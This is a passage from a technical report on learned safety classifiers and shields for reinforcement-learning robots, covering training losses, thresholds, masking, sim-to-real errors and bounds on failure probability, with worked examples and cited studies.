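The margin l(s) comes from a formula, and the network learns only the correction r(s). V can never exceed l, so the network can't classify a failure state as safe, however badly it fits the labels. It can still classify a dangerous state as safe if the correction is too small. When Derajić trained networks to predict V directly, the false-safe rate rose on 13 of 15 simulated systems. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, it rose from 0.2% to 20.4%.

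### Unequal weights in the loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on the examples. Engineers can make false-safe errors count for more. Lavanakul and colleagues train a network to divide the available actions with a straight boundary, which they call a discriminating hyperplane. For each state x, the network outputs a direction a(x) and a limit b(x), and an action u passes if its score

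h(x, u) = a(x)·u − b(x)

is at least zero. For a robot that only accelerates or brakes, the boundary is a limit on its acceleration. Their loss is equivalent to

L = (1/N) [γ_pos × (sum of max(h, 0) over unsafe actions) + γ_neg × (sum of max(−h, 0) over safe actions)]

where N is the number of sampled states. The first sum contains the false-safe errors and the second the false-unsafe errors. With γ_pos = 10 and γ_neg = 1, a false-safe error costs as much as ten false-unsafe errors of the same size.

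The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler loss that only counts errors. If an action has a probability q of being unsafe given what the network can observe, the output "safe" has the lower expected cost when

q < γ_neg / (γ_pos + γ_neg)

This limit is 50% with equal weights, about 9% with weights of 10 and 1, and 1% with weights of 99 and 1. The weights therefore matter mainly where the examples leave the label uncertain. They have little effect in regions without examples, because no error there contributes to the loss.

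### More examples near the boundary

Most states are easy to classify, so evenly spread samples contain little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If engineers sample 10,000 states evenly across speeds up to 6 m/s and distances up to 20 metres, only about 230 will be within 25 centimetres of the boundary. To find more, they can take a safe and an unsafe state at the same speed, simulate the state halfway between them, and repeat with the half that contains the boundary. Ten repetitions narrow a gap of 20 metres to 2 centimetres.

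*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) left a band of states around the obstacle out of the training data in one navigation task. This avoids doubtful labels, but the network's boundary may then fall anywhere in the band. With a conservative simulator, it seems better to keep these states and label them "unsafe" whenever there is doubt.

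Tests also need examples near the boundary. *Contract2Reach* describes a system with 40 state variables on which some methods produced no boundary in certain slices of the state space. The false-safe rate hardly changed because these slices were a tiny part of the whole space.

### A stricter threshold

Many classifiers output a score, and engineers choose how high it must be for an action to count as safe. If a network's estimate of V is at most 0.3 too high, requiring an estimate of at least 0.3 instead of 0 removes all false-safe errors. Engineers usually don't know the largest error, so they estimate it from examples kept out of training. They might choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 1% of the unsafe examples pass.

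The same threshold applies everywhere, so setting it to account for the worst errors also makes the classifier more cautious in regions where it is accurate. A single badly fitted region can make the whole classifier unusable. In that case, collecting more examples from that region is better than raising the threshold further.

Choosing and testing the threshold on the same examples would make the result look too good. If engineers try 100 thresholds, one may pass the test by luck. The final test therefore needs new runs, and if engineers change the threshold after that test, they need more new runs to test it again.

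### Pessimism in the critic

Reinforcement learning offers another place to add caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic Q(s, a) that estimates the probability of failure after an action, and they deliberately make it overestimate. Their loss has three terms:

L = α × [−(average Q for actions the current policy would choose) + (average Q for actions in the data)] + ½ × (average squared error in the Bellman equation)

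Reducing the first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy likes, and reducing the second lowers it for actions that the agent has already tried. The third term keeps the estimates consistent with the recorded outcomes. If the critic could adjust each estimate separately, the result for one update would be

Q(s, a) = ordinary estimate + α × (π/β − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data for that state. Take α = 0.05. If the policy chooses an action 40% of the time but it makes up only 10% of the data, its estimated risk rises by 0.15. If the policy chooses another action only 5% of the time and it also makes up 10% of the data, its estimated risk falls by 0.025.

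The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of an individual action. This makes it less reliable as a classifier for other agents, which may prefer the actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a limit on the failure probability of each updated policy. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

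Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate and δ limits how much the policy changes in one update. ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk in any state. The overestimate lowers the limit on failure probability, as intended, but with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Unless ε_C is tiny or the overestimate is large, the formula allows a failure probability above 100%, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods in five simulated robot tasks. The agent still fails sometimes during training, but these failures do no harm in a simulator.

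Tabbara and Sibai use a similar idea for a safety score B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Two terms in their loss penalise a safe example whose score is too low and an unsafe example whose score is too high. A further term lowers the scores of states that the data may not cover. From each safe example, it uses a learned model to predict the states x′ᵥ that several random actions v would lead to, and adds

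w × τ ln Σᵥ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/τ)

This expression is a smooth maximum, so training mostly lowers the highest score among the predicted states. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, its value before multiplying by w is 2.17 when τ = 1 and almost exactly 2 when τ = 0.1.

If a predicted state resembles a safe example, the term for safe examples pushes its score back up. If it resembles nothing in the data, its score stays reduced. This method works better than the extreme labelling described earlier, which marked every state reached by a random action "unsafe", because nearby safe examples can offset a penalty but not a fixed label. In four simulated environments, filters trained with the penalty kept agents safer than the existing methods tested, with little effect on their task performance.

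### Learned safe sets on 15 systems

In October 2026, Derajić published a comparison of three ways to train a safety function on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables. The first uses no labels, only the equation that the safety value must satisfy. The second adds labels from randomly sampled action sequences, and the third adds labels from the search over extreme actions. Derajić kept the networks and training settings otherwise the same and repeated each training five times.

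To test a function, Derajić started runs from states it judged safe and from states it judged unsafe, then followed the actions that the function itself recommended. The false-safe rate is the share of states judged safe from which the run failed. The false-unsafe rate is the share of states judged unsafe from which it succeeded. These are the results for the eight systems with the largest differences or the most variables, with the false-safe rate first and the false-unsafe rate second:

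| System | Equation only | Sampled actions | Extreme actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100% / 0% | 0% / 16.0% | 0% / 1.1% |
| Vertical drone | 36.8% / 4.7% | no safe states / 4.7% | 0% / 1.9% |
| Pole on a cart | 88.1% / 0.7% | no safe states / 4.1% | 0.2% / 2.6% |
| Robot near a pedestrian | 6.1% / 4.5% | 0.3% / 37.1% | 0.2% / 2.4% |
| Landing rocket | 76.5% / 0.1% | 56.4% / 3.0% | 1.2% / 6.0% |
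| Trunk of a four-legged robot | 100% / 0% | no safe states / 0% | 0.1% / 3.1% |
| Underwater vehicle | 22.2% / 0.8% | 0.6% / 5.2% | 1.0% / 2.3% |
| Quadrotor | 5.8% / 11.2% | 1.2% / 9.5% | 1.1% / 10.1% |

On the other seven systems, both kinds of labels gave false-safe rates below 1.2% and false-unsafe rates between about 1% and 11%.

With sampled actions, the safe set was empty on three systems in all five repetitions. These systems are hard to keep safe without a strong, sustained response, such as pushing a falling pole with full force. Random sampling rarely finds such a response, so too many states are labelled unsafe. Training on the equation alone also failed. For the inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, four of the five repetitions produced an empty safe set, and in the fifth every state judged safe led to failure.

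The rocket results show why cautious labels should not be relied on alone. Random sampling can err only by missing escape routes, and the network classified only a small part of the state space as safe. Even so, more than half of the states in that part led to failure. The test followed the actions the network recommended, so some of these failures may be due to poor actions rather than truly dangerous states.

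The same feature can make the false-unsafe rate too low. If a network recommends bad actions, runs from the states it judges unsafe will fail even where a better policy would succeed. So on the seven systems with at most four variables, Derajić also compared the learned safe sets with ones calculated on a grid. The overlap (the states in both sets as a share of those in either) was 93% to 99.8% with extreme actions. For the inverted pendulum, it was 96% with extreme actions, 34% with sampled ones and 2% with the equation alone.

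Good labels can also stop helping if the equation has too much weight in the loss. For the pendulum, training worked well when the equation had at most half the weight. At 70%, the safe set was empty in every repetition, and at 90%, every state classified as safe was unsafe. An engineer who looked only at the false-unsafe rate could miss both failures. Other comparisons gave less extreme results. In one example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the learned methods produced cautious but usable safe sets, while classical methods generally did poorly.

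Derajić used the same model, without disturbances, for labelling, training and testing, so all these errors come from the labels and the fitting. For a real robot, the training model was slightly conservative, with the robot and pedestrians made 5 centimetres larger than in reality to allow for slipping wheels and delayed sensors. Pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path in ten trials, and it avoided all of them, but with so few trials the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

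## How does the classifier protect an agent while it learns?

The shield sits between the agent and the machine it controls. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The sensors deliver an observation.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The classifier evaluates the observation and the proposed action together.
4. If the output is "safe", the machine executes the action. Otherwise the shield substitutes another one.
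5. The agent receives a reward and the next observation, and updates its policy.

In the earlier example, the braking robot is 6.5 metres from the wall, and keeping its speed of 6 m/s for another 0.1 seconds counts as unsafe, so the shield brakes instead. The real brakes slow the robot at 4 m/s², so it ends the step 5.92 metres from the wall at 5.6 m/s. If the agent again proposes keeping its speed, the shield allows it, because the robot would have 5.36 metres left and could stop within 5.23 metres even with the weakest simulated brakes (3 m/s²). The shield rejects the next such proposal. If the agent keeps proposing this, the robot will jerk between coasting and braking, which engineers call chattering.

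### Masking and overriding

The shield can also act before the agent chooses, by running the classifier on every available action and masking the unsafe ones so that the agent can pick only from the rest. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this with MaskablePPO, a version of the learning algorithm PPO that accepts such a mask. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) argue that masking interferes less than overriding, because the agent may still choose any safe action instead of having to accept a particular one.

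Masking works well for a short list of actions. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combinations, and the classifier can't check them all at every step. Overriding needs only one check per proposal and works with any learning algorithm, but the shield must have a replacement ready. The simplest replacement is the fallback policy's action. The shield in Wu and colleagues' robot game first searches for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one and uses the fallback only if it finds none, which usually preserves more of what the agent was trying to do.

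### Which action gets the credit?

When the shield overrides the agent, the learning algorithm has to attach the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent correctly estimates that braking will earn a total reward of 6, but expects 10 from keeping its speed because it has not yet learned about the wall. Whenever it proposes keeping its speed, the shield brakes instead.

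- If the executed action gets the credit, the estimate for keeping speed stays at 10. The agent never finds out that this proposal leads to braking, so it continues to make it.
- If the proposed action gets the credit, its estimate falls to 6. The agent now has no reason to prefer either action.
- If the proposed action gets the credit minus a penalty of 1 for the override, its estimate falls to 5, and the agent starts to brake by itself.

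In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues train a task policy and a fallback policy from the same experience. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, and the fallback policy learns from the action the robot executed. The researchers expect that learning from proposed actions will stop the task policy from repeating unsafe ones. In the example above, it would do so only if some other action, such as slowing down gently a little earlier, earned more reward than the override.

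The penalty also applies to harmless actions that the classifier wrongly rejects. If the penalty is large, the agent learns to stay far from the boundary, even when the reward is highest near it.

### When the classifier rejects every action

A safe state always has at least one safe action. If the classifier rejects every action, either the state is already dangerous, perhaps because of a gust stronger than any in the simulator, or the classifier has made a false-unsafe error. The shield can't distinguish these cases, but it must still choose an action. When Könighofer and colleagues use a fixed risk limit, they let the agent take the least risky action if none meets the limit. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't rank the rejected actions, so designers should either keep the underlying score or have the shield switch to the fallback policy.

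The fallback must come from the same analysis as the labels. If engineers label actions by simulating full braking, "safe" means only that full braking will prevent a collision. Suppose they later protect the robot's cargo by installing a gentler fallback that decelerates at 2 m/s². The classifier still lets the robot get as close as 6 metres to the wall at 6 m/s. The gentler fallback needs 9 metres to stop, so the robot hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even though every label was correct for the original fallback.

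The same problem arises when one network learns the safety value and another learns the fallback. If the fallback performs worse than the value predicts, the shield intervenes too late. In one of Hsu and colleagues' simulated rooms, the fallback steered the robot around an obstacle, then away from its target and towards a wall, where it got stuck.

### Does a shield ruin learning?

A common objection is that a shield limits what the agent can achieve, because it takes away options and the experience that would come with them. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect shield has no such effect in the long run. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The shield is perfect if

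1. φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a, and
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

They treat the shield as part of the environment, so a proposal earns whatever reward the executed action earns. The best achievable total reward V then satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × average V(next state) }

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the next state follows from φ(s, a). By the first condition, φ produces only safe actions. By the second, it can produce every one of them. Choosing from all proposals is therefore the same as choosing from the safe actions:

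V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ × average V(next state) }

This equation describes the best policy among those that never fail. Each equation has only one solution, so the two solutions are equal. An agent that learns the best policy behind the shield and keeps the shield afterwards therefore earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without the shield.

The theorem also requires that every run starts in a safe state, rewards are bounded, and the environment, rewards and shield do not change. The learning algorithm must be one that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment, which usually means trying every relevant action often enough. The theorem does not establish how long learning takes.

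Each false-safe error by a learned classifier breaks the first condition, and each false-unsafe error breaks the second. False-safe errors may matter more during learning than in a test on random states, because an agent that earns more reward near the boundary will return to the places where the classifier makes these errors. The theorem also assumes that both the agent and the shield know the state, but many classifiers receive observations that leave it uncertain.

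A conservative simulator deliberately violates the second condition. But by the same proof, a classifier that exactly reproduces the simulator's labels lets the agent learn the best policy that counts as safe in the simulator. The agent then loses only the value of the options the simulator rules out, such as higher speeds for the braking robot.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe learning. In one task, a car had to drive to a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. They compared two shields with ordinary learning, in which a violation ended the run, and with CPO, an established method that allows violations up to a set limit.

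The first shield applied a threshold to a learned safety value, much like a classifier. It allowed fewer violations than either method without a shield, but did not prevent them all. The second shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop without a violation. It allowed no violations in five repetitions of either task. With either shield, the final reward was at least as high as without one. On the circle, the second shield also led to faster learning and a clearly higher reward. Without a shield, the car often hit the wall there while trying to go fast, and the shield prevented many of these wasted attempts.

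These tests had no reality gap, since the agent, the shield and the fallback all used the same simulator. The fallback had trained in it for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task itself. This approach helps only if the failures during those two million steps do no harm, which is why the safety part is trained in simulation.

### From simulation to a "lab" and then to real rooms

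Sim-to-Lab-to-Real is probably the earlier work closest to the whole approach in this report. Hsu and colleagues trained a robot to cross a room to a target, using a colour camera and the target's distance and direction. The training had three stages: a simulation with randomly arranged rooms, a "lab" with more specific conditions, and real rooms. The lab stands for a place such as a test track, where robots practise under realistic conditions and accidents matter, but in this study it was also a simulation.

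In the first stage, the robot learned a task policy, a fallback policy and a safety value, all directly from images. The safety value was a prediction of the robot's clearance from obstacles. The robot learned it using the discounted safety Bellman equation, with a discount factor that rose from 0.8 towards 1 during training. The simulator varied the rooms and camera angles at random, so it used ordinary domain randomisation and was not conservative.

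Hsu and colleagues introduced the shield gradually. At first the fallback policy chose many or all of the actions and the shield was off. Over time the task policy took over and the shield became active more often. When they kept the shield fully active from the start, or let the fallback choose every action throughout, violations halved. But the robot also explored less and later reached its target less often, though the constant shield had this effect mainly in the furnished rooms. A shield that is strict from the first step can therefore hamper learning, especially if its safety value is still poor. There was also little reason to prevent crashes at this stage, since they did no damage.

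In the lab stage, the shield was always active and replaced an action with the fallback's whenever the predicted clearance was too small. The networks no longer changed. The task policy could follow many routes, depending on a random input, and the robot learned only which of these behaviours to favour in the new rooms.

Across five kinds of lab, this approach reduced violations during training by 4% to 77% compared with earlier safe-learning methods. Two of those methods also used a learned safety check, but trained it only on whether a collision had occurred. Their checks marked thinner unsafe regions around obstacles, which left the robot less time to turn away. In a version with a single task policy, skipping the first stage raised violations in three of the labs by 60%, 11% and 65%.

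The study also gives a statistical guarantee for new rooms. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of lab rooms,

average result in new rooms ≥ average result in the lab − √{ [KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) }

N is the number of lab rooms, and KL measures how far the lab stage has changed the mix of behaviours. With δ = 1%, the formula subtracts at least 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and at least 19.5 for 100 rooms, so the method needs many rooms. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of this formula, then tested the policies on a four-legged robot, with three runs in each of ten real places. The table gives the share of collision-free runs for policies trained in 1,000 realistic lab rooms.

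| Policy | Guaranteed | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Without a shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Earlier method with a safety check | none | 71.3% | 66.7% |

With the shield, the robot had collisions in 4 of the 30 real runs and reached its target in 23. In the other three, all in one cluttered room, the shield kept turning the robot away from the centre until time ran out. With a less strict threshold, the robot reached the target there.

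The guarantee covers only the average, and its lower limit of 70.8% still allows a collision in almost three runs out of ten. It also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the lab rooms. The 30 real runs are consistent with the guarantee but are too few to test it closely. The improvement over the policy without a shield is much clearer evidence that the shield helps.

### Taking the shield away, or adding it later

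The theorem by Oh and colleagues applies only while the shield stays in place. In a 2022 study, Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of the computer game Snake to examine what happens without it. Their shield calculates the risk of each route while the snake is on its way to the next junction, then masks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one.

Agents performed better during learning with the shield than without it, but in most experiments their learned policies were less safe than those of unshielded agents once the shield was removed. An agent that never collides gets no negative reward for collisions, so it may rate a deadly route as highly as any other. Könighofer and colleagues also tried shields that gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action, but the resulting policies were usually still less safe. One possible reason is that a shielded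 agent rarely enters dangerous situations and so has little practice getting out of them. The researchers concluded that the shield has to stay on after training.

Wu and colleagues (September 2026) tested the reverse, adding a shield to agents that had trained without one. In simulation, their robots played the symmetric race to reach each other's line and a second game in which one robot attacked and the other defended. Each cell gives the share of games won, then the share without a safety violation.

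| Training method | Symmetric game, no shield | Symmetric game, shield added | Attack and defence, no shield | Attack and defence, shield added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0% / 84.2% | 51.3% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 69.7% | 46.0% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% / 75.9% | 53.5% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 68.9% | 41.6% / 76.6% |
| Budget for violations (CPO) | 37.6% / 65.3% | 40.5% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 71.4% |
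| Penalty that adapts | 37.2% / 69.1% | 44.6% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 67.6% | 49.5% / 75.7% |
| Shield during training too | not tested | 76.5% / 90.0% | not tested | 77.5% / 87.9% |

Adding the shield to robots that had trained without it usually improved safety, but it hardly changed their win rate in the symmetric game and lowered it for three of the four methods in the other game. These robots kept proposing actions that the shield changed. The robots that trained with the shield won far more often, with similar or better safety. Nobody tested them without it, so the table doesn't show how much they depended on it.

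Even they violated a safety rule in about one game in ten, so the learned shield was far from perfect. Wu and colleagues also let a real robot play against a person, with ten games in each role. The robot trained with the shield achieved its aim in 14 of the 20 games and violated a rule three times. The best of the four robots without a shield achieved its aim in 11 games and violated a rule six times.

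### A learned filter on a robot hand

In the largest recent test on real hardware, a robot hand had to turn and move objects without dropping them. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, gave the hand 4,800 goals with a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass, half of them with a safety filter and half without. They added the filter after the task policy had finished training in simulation, so the test shows how a filter protects a trained agent rather than one that is still learning.

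This filter doesn't classify actions. It adds a small correction δ to every one, and it learned in simulation to maximise the sum of

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/n)

over all steps until the hand drops the object. Here n = 16 is the number of joints. A step without a correction earns 1 and a corrected step earns less, so the filter learns to keep the object in the hand with small changes. The weight w sets the price of a correction, and engineers can still change it after training. The tests on the 4,800 goals used w = 0.5.

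| How the hand locates the object | Filter | Goals reached | Drops in 1,200 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-capture cameras | No | 95.2% | 16 |
| Motion-capture cameras | Yes | 91.5% | 4 |
| Depth camera on the wrist | No | 71.8% | 88 |
| Depth camera on the wrist | Yes | 66.7% | 46 |

If the filter had no effect and the drops were independent, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. With the wrist camera, most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, for which the filter reduced drops only from 51 to 40. Position estimates from the camera images were often wrong for the real wineglass, and the filter had to rely on the same images.

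In simulation, Chuang and colleagues also tried the kind of shield described in this section, which switches to a fallback when a learned safety value predicts a failure. With the rubber duck, the shield reduced drops only from 9.1% to 8.2% of goals, and the share of goals reached fell from 92.1% to 79.3%. The correcting filter reduced drops to 4.5% and still reached 91.3% of goals. Chuang and colleagues noticed that an object in an apparently firm grip could slip after a barely visible finger movement. This may explain the difference, because the shield acts only after it predicts a failure, while the filter constantly makes small corrections that can help even when a slip comes with little or no warning.

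## What goes wrong when the simulator differs from the real system?

A simulator can differ from the real system in how the system moves, in what its sensors measure or in which situations occur, and the network adds errors of its own. For the braking robot, the main sources of error are:

| Source of error | Example | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator lacks a real outcome | The real brakes can be weaker than the weakest simulated ones | False-safe |
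| The simulator allows an outcome that never occurs | The simulated brakes can be weaker than the real ones ever are | False-unsafe |
| The state lacks a variable | The floor may be wet or dry, but the classifier has no input for this | False-safe on wet floors or false-unsafe on dry ones |
| The real sensors differ from the simulated ones | The real sensor gives a distance that is too long or too short | False-safe if too long, false-unsafe if too short |
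| The training runs lack a situation | The robot drives faster than in any run | Either |
| The network fits the labels badly | It puts the boundary too near the wall or too far from it | False-safe if too near, false-unsafe if too far |

In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) deliberately made a shield's model wrong. Their robot crosses a grid representing a frozen lake and must avoid falling into holes. At first each action moved the robot one tile, and the shield kept it out of the holes. The researchers then changed the environment so that each action moved the robot two tiles. The shield still predicted one-tile moves, so it failed until it had updated its model over several episodes.

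Outcomes that exist only in the simulator cause the opposite error. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a safety filter for robot arms, notes that a simulator can record contact between objects that are visibly apart. The objects really overlapped in 89% of the recorded collisions without the filter, but in only 41% with it. Labels from such a simulator would count many harmless movements as failures, and a raw count of collisions would understate how much the filter helps.

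If a variable is missing, the labels determine which error the network makes. If 95% of the simulated floors are dry and both errors have equal weight, the network will output "safe" for all floors, including the wet ones. Under the cautious rule, it will instead reject safe actions on dry floors.

Rare but large sensor errors are hard to cover with a margin. Suppose the real distance sensor is as accurate as the simulated one 99% of the time, but in the other 1% a reflection makes the wall appear 2 metres too far away. Over 100 independent readings, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error, and a single error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. If a robot is 4.6 metres from the wall at 6 m/s and the error delays braking by 0.1 seconds, the robot has 4 metres left but needs 4.5 to stop.

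Situations missing from the training data can also weaken protection against dangers that the data do contain. In the earlier example from Seo and colleagues, a car had to avoid both a familiar forbidden area and an unfamiliar one. The world model wrongly predicted that the car would jump out of the unfamiliar area. A filter trained on such predictions may treat that area as an escape route and let the car get too close to the familiar one.

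### Cautious brakes and a missing delay

Different errors can partly cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose the designers assume that the robot's brakes slow it by b = 3 m/s², while the true value is 4. They also assume that the brakes respond at once, but in reality they respond after t seconds. The caution about the brakes gives the robot a spare distance of

v²/(2 × 3) − v²/(2 × 4) = v²/24

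During the delay, the robot travels vt metres at full speed. The simulator is conservative only if the spare distance covers this:

v²/24 ≥ vt, or v ≥ 24t

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 4.8 m/s. The simulator is conservative above this speed and overestimates safety below it.

| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Real stopping distance | Spare distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s | 0.96 m | 1.20 m | −0.24 m |
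| 4.8 m/s | 3.84 m | 3.84 m | 0 |
| 6 m/s | 6.00 m | 5.70 m | 0.30 m |
| 12 m/s | 24.00 m | 20.40 m | 3.60 m |

The shortfall is greatest at 2.4 m/s. If a robot moving at that speed starts braking at the simulated limit, it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The classifier is cautious at high speeds, so engineers who tested it only there, where a crash would do the most damage, would miss the shortfall.

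Assuming even weaker brakes still leaves the simulator too optimistic at low speeds. With b = 2, this happens below 1.6 m/s, and with b = 1, below about 0.5 m/s. However small the assumed b, the spare distance shrinks with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay shrinks only in proportion to it, so the delay distance is larger at low enough speeds. Assuming weaker brakes also lengthens the simulated stopping distance. With b = 1, the simulated robot needs 18 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If the designers keep b = 3 and add the delay to the simulator, it needs 7.2 metres, and the simulator is conservative at every speed.

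Being conservative about one quantity doesn't protect against an error in another, so designers have to consider each uncertain quantity separately, including those they would normally leave out. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* varies only two parameters in its experiments, and warns that a safety evaluation is less trustworthy if it relies on nominal values being close to the true ones.

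### Car controllers that performed flawlessly in simulation

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, compared the highway-driving simulator highway-env with a mathematical model based on the task's written specification and found several differences. The model stands in for the real system here, because no physical car was involved. A neural network drives a car in a single lane and chooses at each step whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

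In the model, the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The controlled car may have weaker brakes and may take up to T seconds to react. If it is already braking, the main safety condition is

x + v²/(2b_min) + L < x′ + v′²/(2b_max)

Here x and v are the controlled car's position and speed, x′ and v′ are those of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The controlled car can rely on braking at b_min, while the car in front can brake at up to b_max. The condition requires at least a car's length between their positions after both have stopped. Prebet and colleagues added terms for reaction time and proved that a controller that follows the resulting rule never collides with the car in front, however long the trip.

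The simulator's brake action did not match the specification, in which "brake" always slows a moving car. By default, braking in the simulator lowered the car's target speed by 5, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting in which the network controls acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

They then searched all possible inputs and found 14,917 regions of inputs where this network chose an unsafe action. Simulated drives that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic.

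The network had performed flawlessly in ordinary tests in its own simulator. Prebet and colleagues also tested it in 1,000 drives in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its guaranteed braking power. The controlled car crashed in 996 of them, although a crash was avoidable from every starting state. A shield based on the mathematical model prevented all these crashes and raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

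Prebet and colleagues identify three probable causes in the training simulator. Cars in front very rarely braked hard, the controlled car always had maximum braking power, and the drives started from only a small part of the possible states. Using the categories in the table above, the first two are missing outcomes and the third is a gap in sampling.

They tried to correct these faults for a second network. Other cars now had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step, and 80% of the drives started in states that were safe according to the model. The researchers also simplified the task by giving all cars the same fixed braking power. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 drives with emergency stops. But the search still found 11,059 regions with unsafe actions, and drives from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.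 A thousand successful drives suggest a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for starting states drawn in the same way, whereas the search specifically targeted states where the network could fail.

In 221 of the drives from these regions, the car would have crashed even with an emergency stop, which the proof had ruled out. The cause was Euler's method, an approximation the simulator used to move the cars in short time steps. These crashes disappeared with shorter steps, though in almost all these cases the crash caused by the network itself remained. The braking robot gives an example of the size of this error. It needs 4.5 metres to stop from 6 m/s, but a simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds gives 4.8 metres if it uses the robot's speed at the start of each step, and 4.2 metres if it uses the speed at the end. This choice can therefore determine whether the simulator is conservative.

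The differences also affected the shield. This type of shield normally checks actions only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. The simulator deviated from the model so much that the shield would have been inactive in most states, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed this requirement.

Throughout the study, the researchers treated the model as correct and attributed every difference to errors in the simulator. They acknowledge that this isn't always justified, and ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions. The written specification supported their choice, but many systems have no such document. When a model and a simulator disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the real system, and you can't tell which by comparing them.

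### How small errors add up

A simulator that is almost right at each step can still be far off over a long run. For a given state and action, the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. Let e be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If e = 0.001, for example, no event in a single step can be more than 0.1 percentage points more likely in reality than in the simulator.

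For a fixed policy and a run of H steps,

|real failure probability − simulated failure probability| ≤ He

The proof uses a standard fact, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also relies on. One can draw a pair of samples, one from each distribution, so that they differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. The argument then goes as follows:

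1. Start a real and a simulated run in the same state, with the same policy.
2. While both are in the same state, draw their next states as such a pair. They separate with a probability of at most e.
3. Over H steps, the probability that they separate at all is at most e added up H times, or He.
4. Runs that never separate have the same outcome, so the failure probabilities can differ by at most He.

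With e = 0.001 and H = 200, which is 20 seconds of driving at 0.1 seconds per step, the bound is 0.2. A robot that never fails in the simulator could therefore fail in up to 20% of real runs, so the bound is too loose to certify that failures are rare. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for the same robot, e would have to be at most 0.00005.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter bound by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap remains after each step, so after H steps the difference is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ. In the example this is 18.1% instead of 20%. No bound can be tighter without further information about the system, because the difference over 200 steps is exactly 18.1% if the real robot has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step and the simulated one never fails.

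The bound is more informative for short runs. Stopping from 6 m/s takes the robot 15 steps, over which the simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. The bound can also show that a policy is dangerous. A policy that fails in 60% of simulated 200-step runs must fail in at least 40% of real ones.

The bound is uninformative for systems whose movements are almost predictable. If the simulator predicts a speed of exactly 5.7 m/s after the next step and the real speed is exactly 5.6 m/s, the total variation distance is 1, its highest possible value, even though braking harder than predicted is harmless when approaching a wall. Random variation reduces the distance, but often not enough. If the speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and the simulator's average is wrong by just 0.01 m/s, the distance is about 0.08, and the bound exceeds 100%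 after 13 steps.

One can also average the error over the states the policy visits, so that the simulator may be wrong about places the policy never goes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves such a version for runs of unlimited length, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ:

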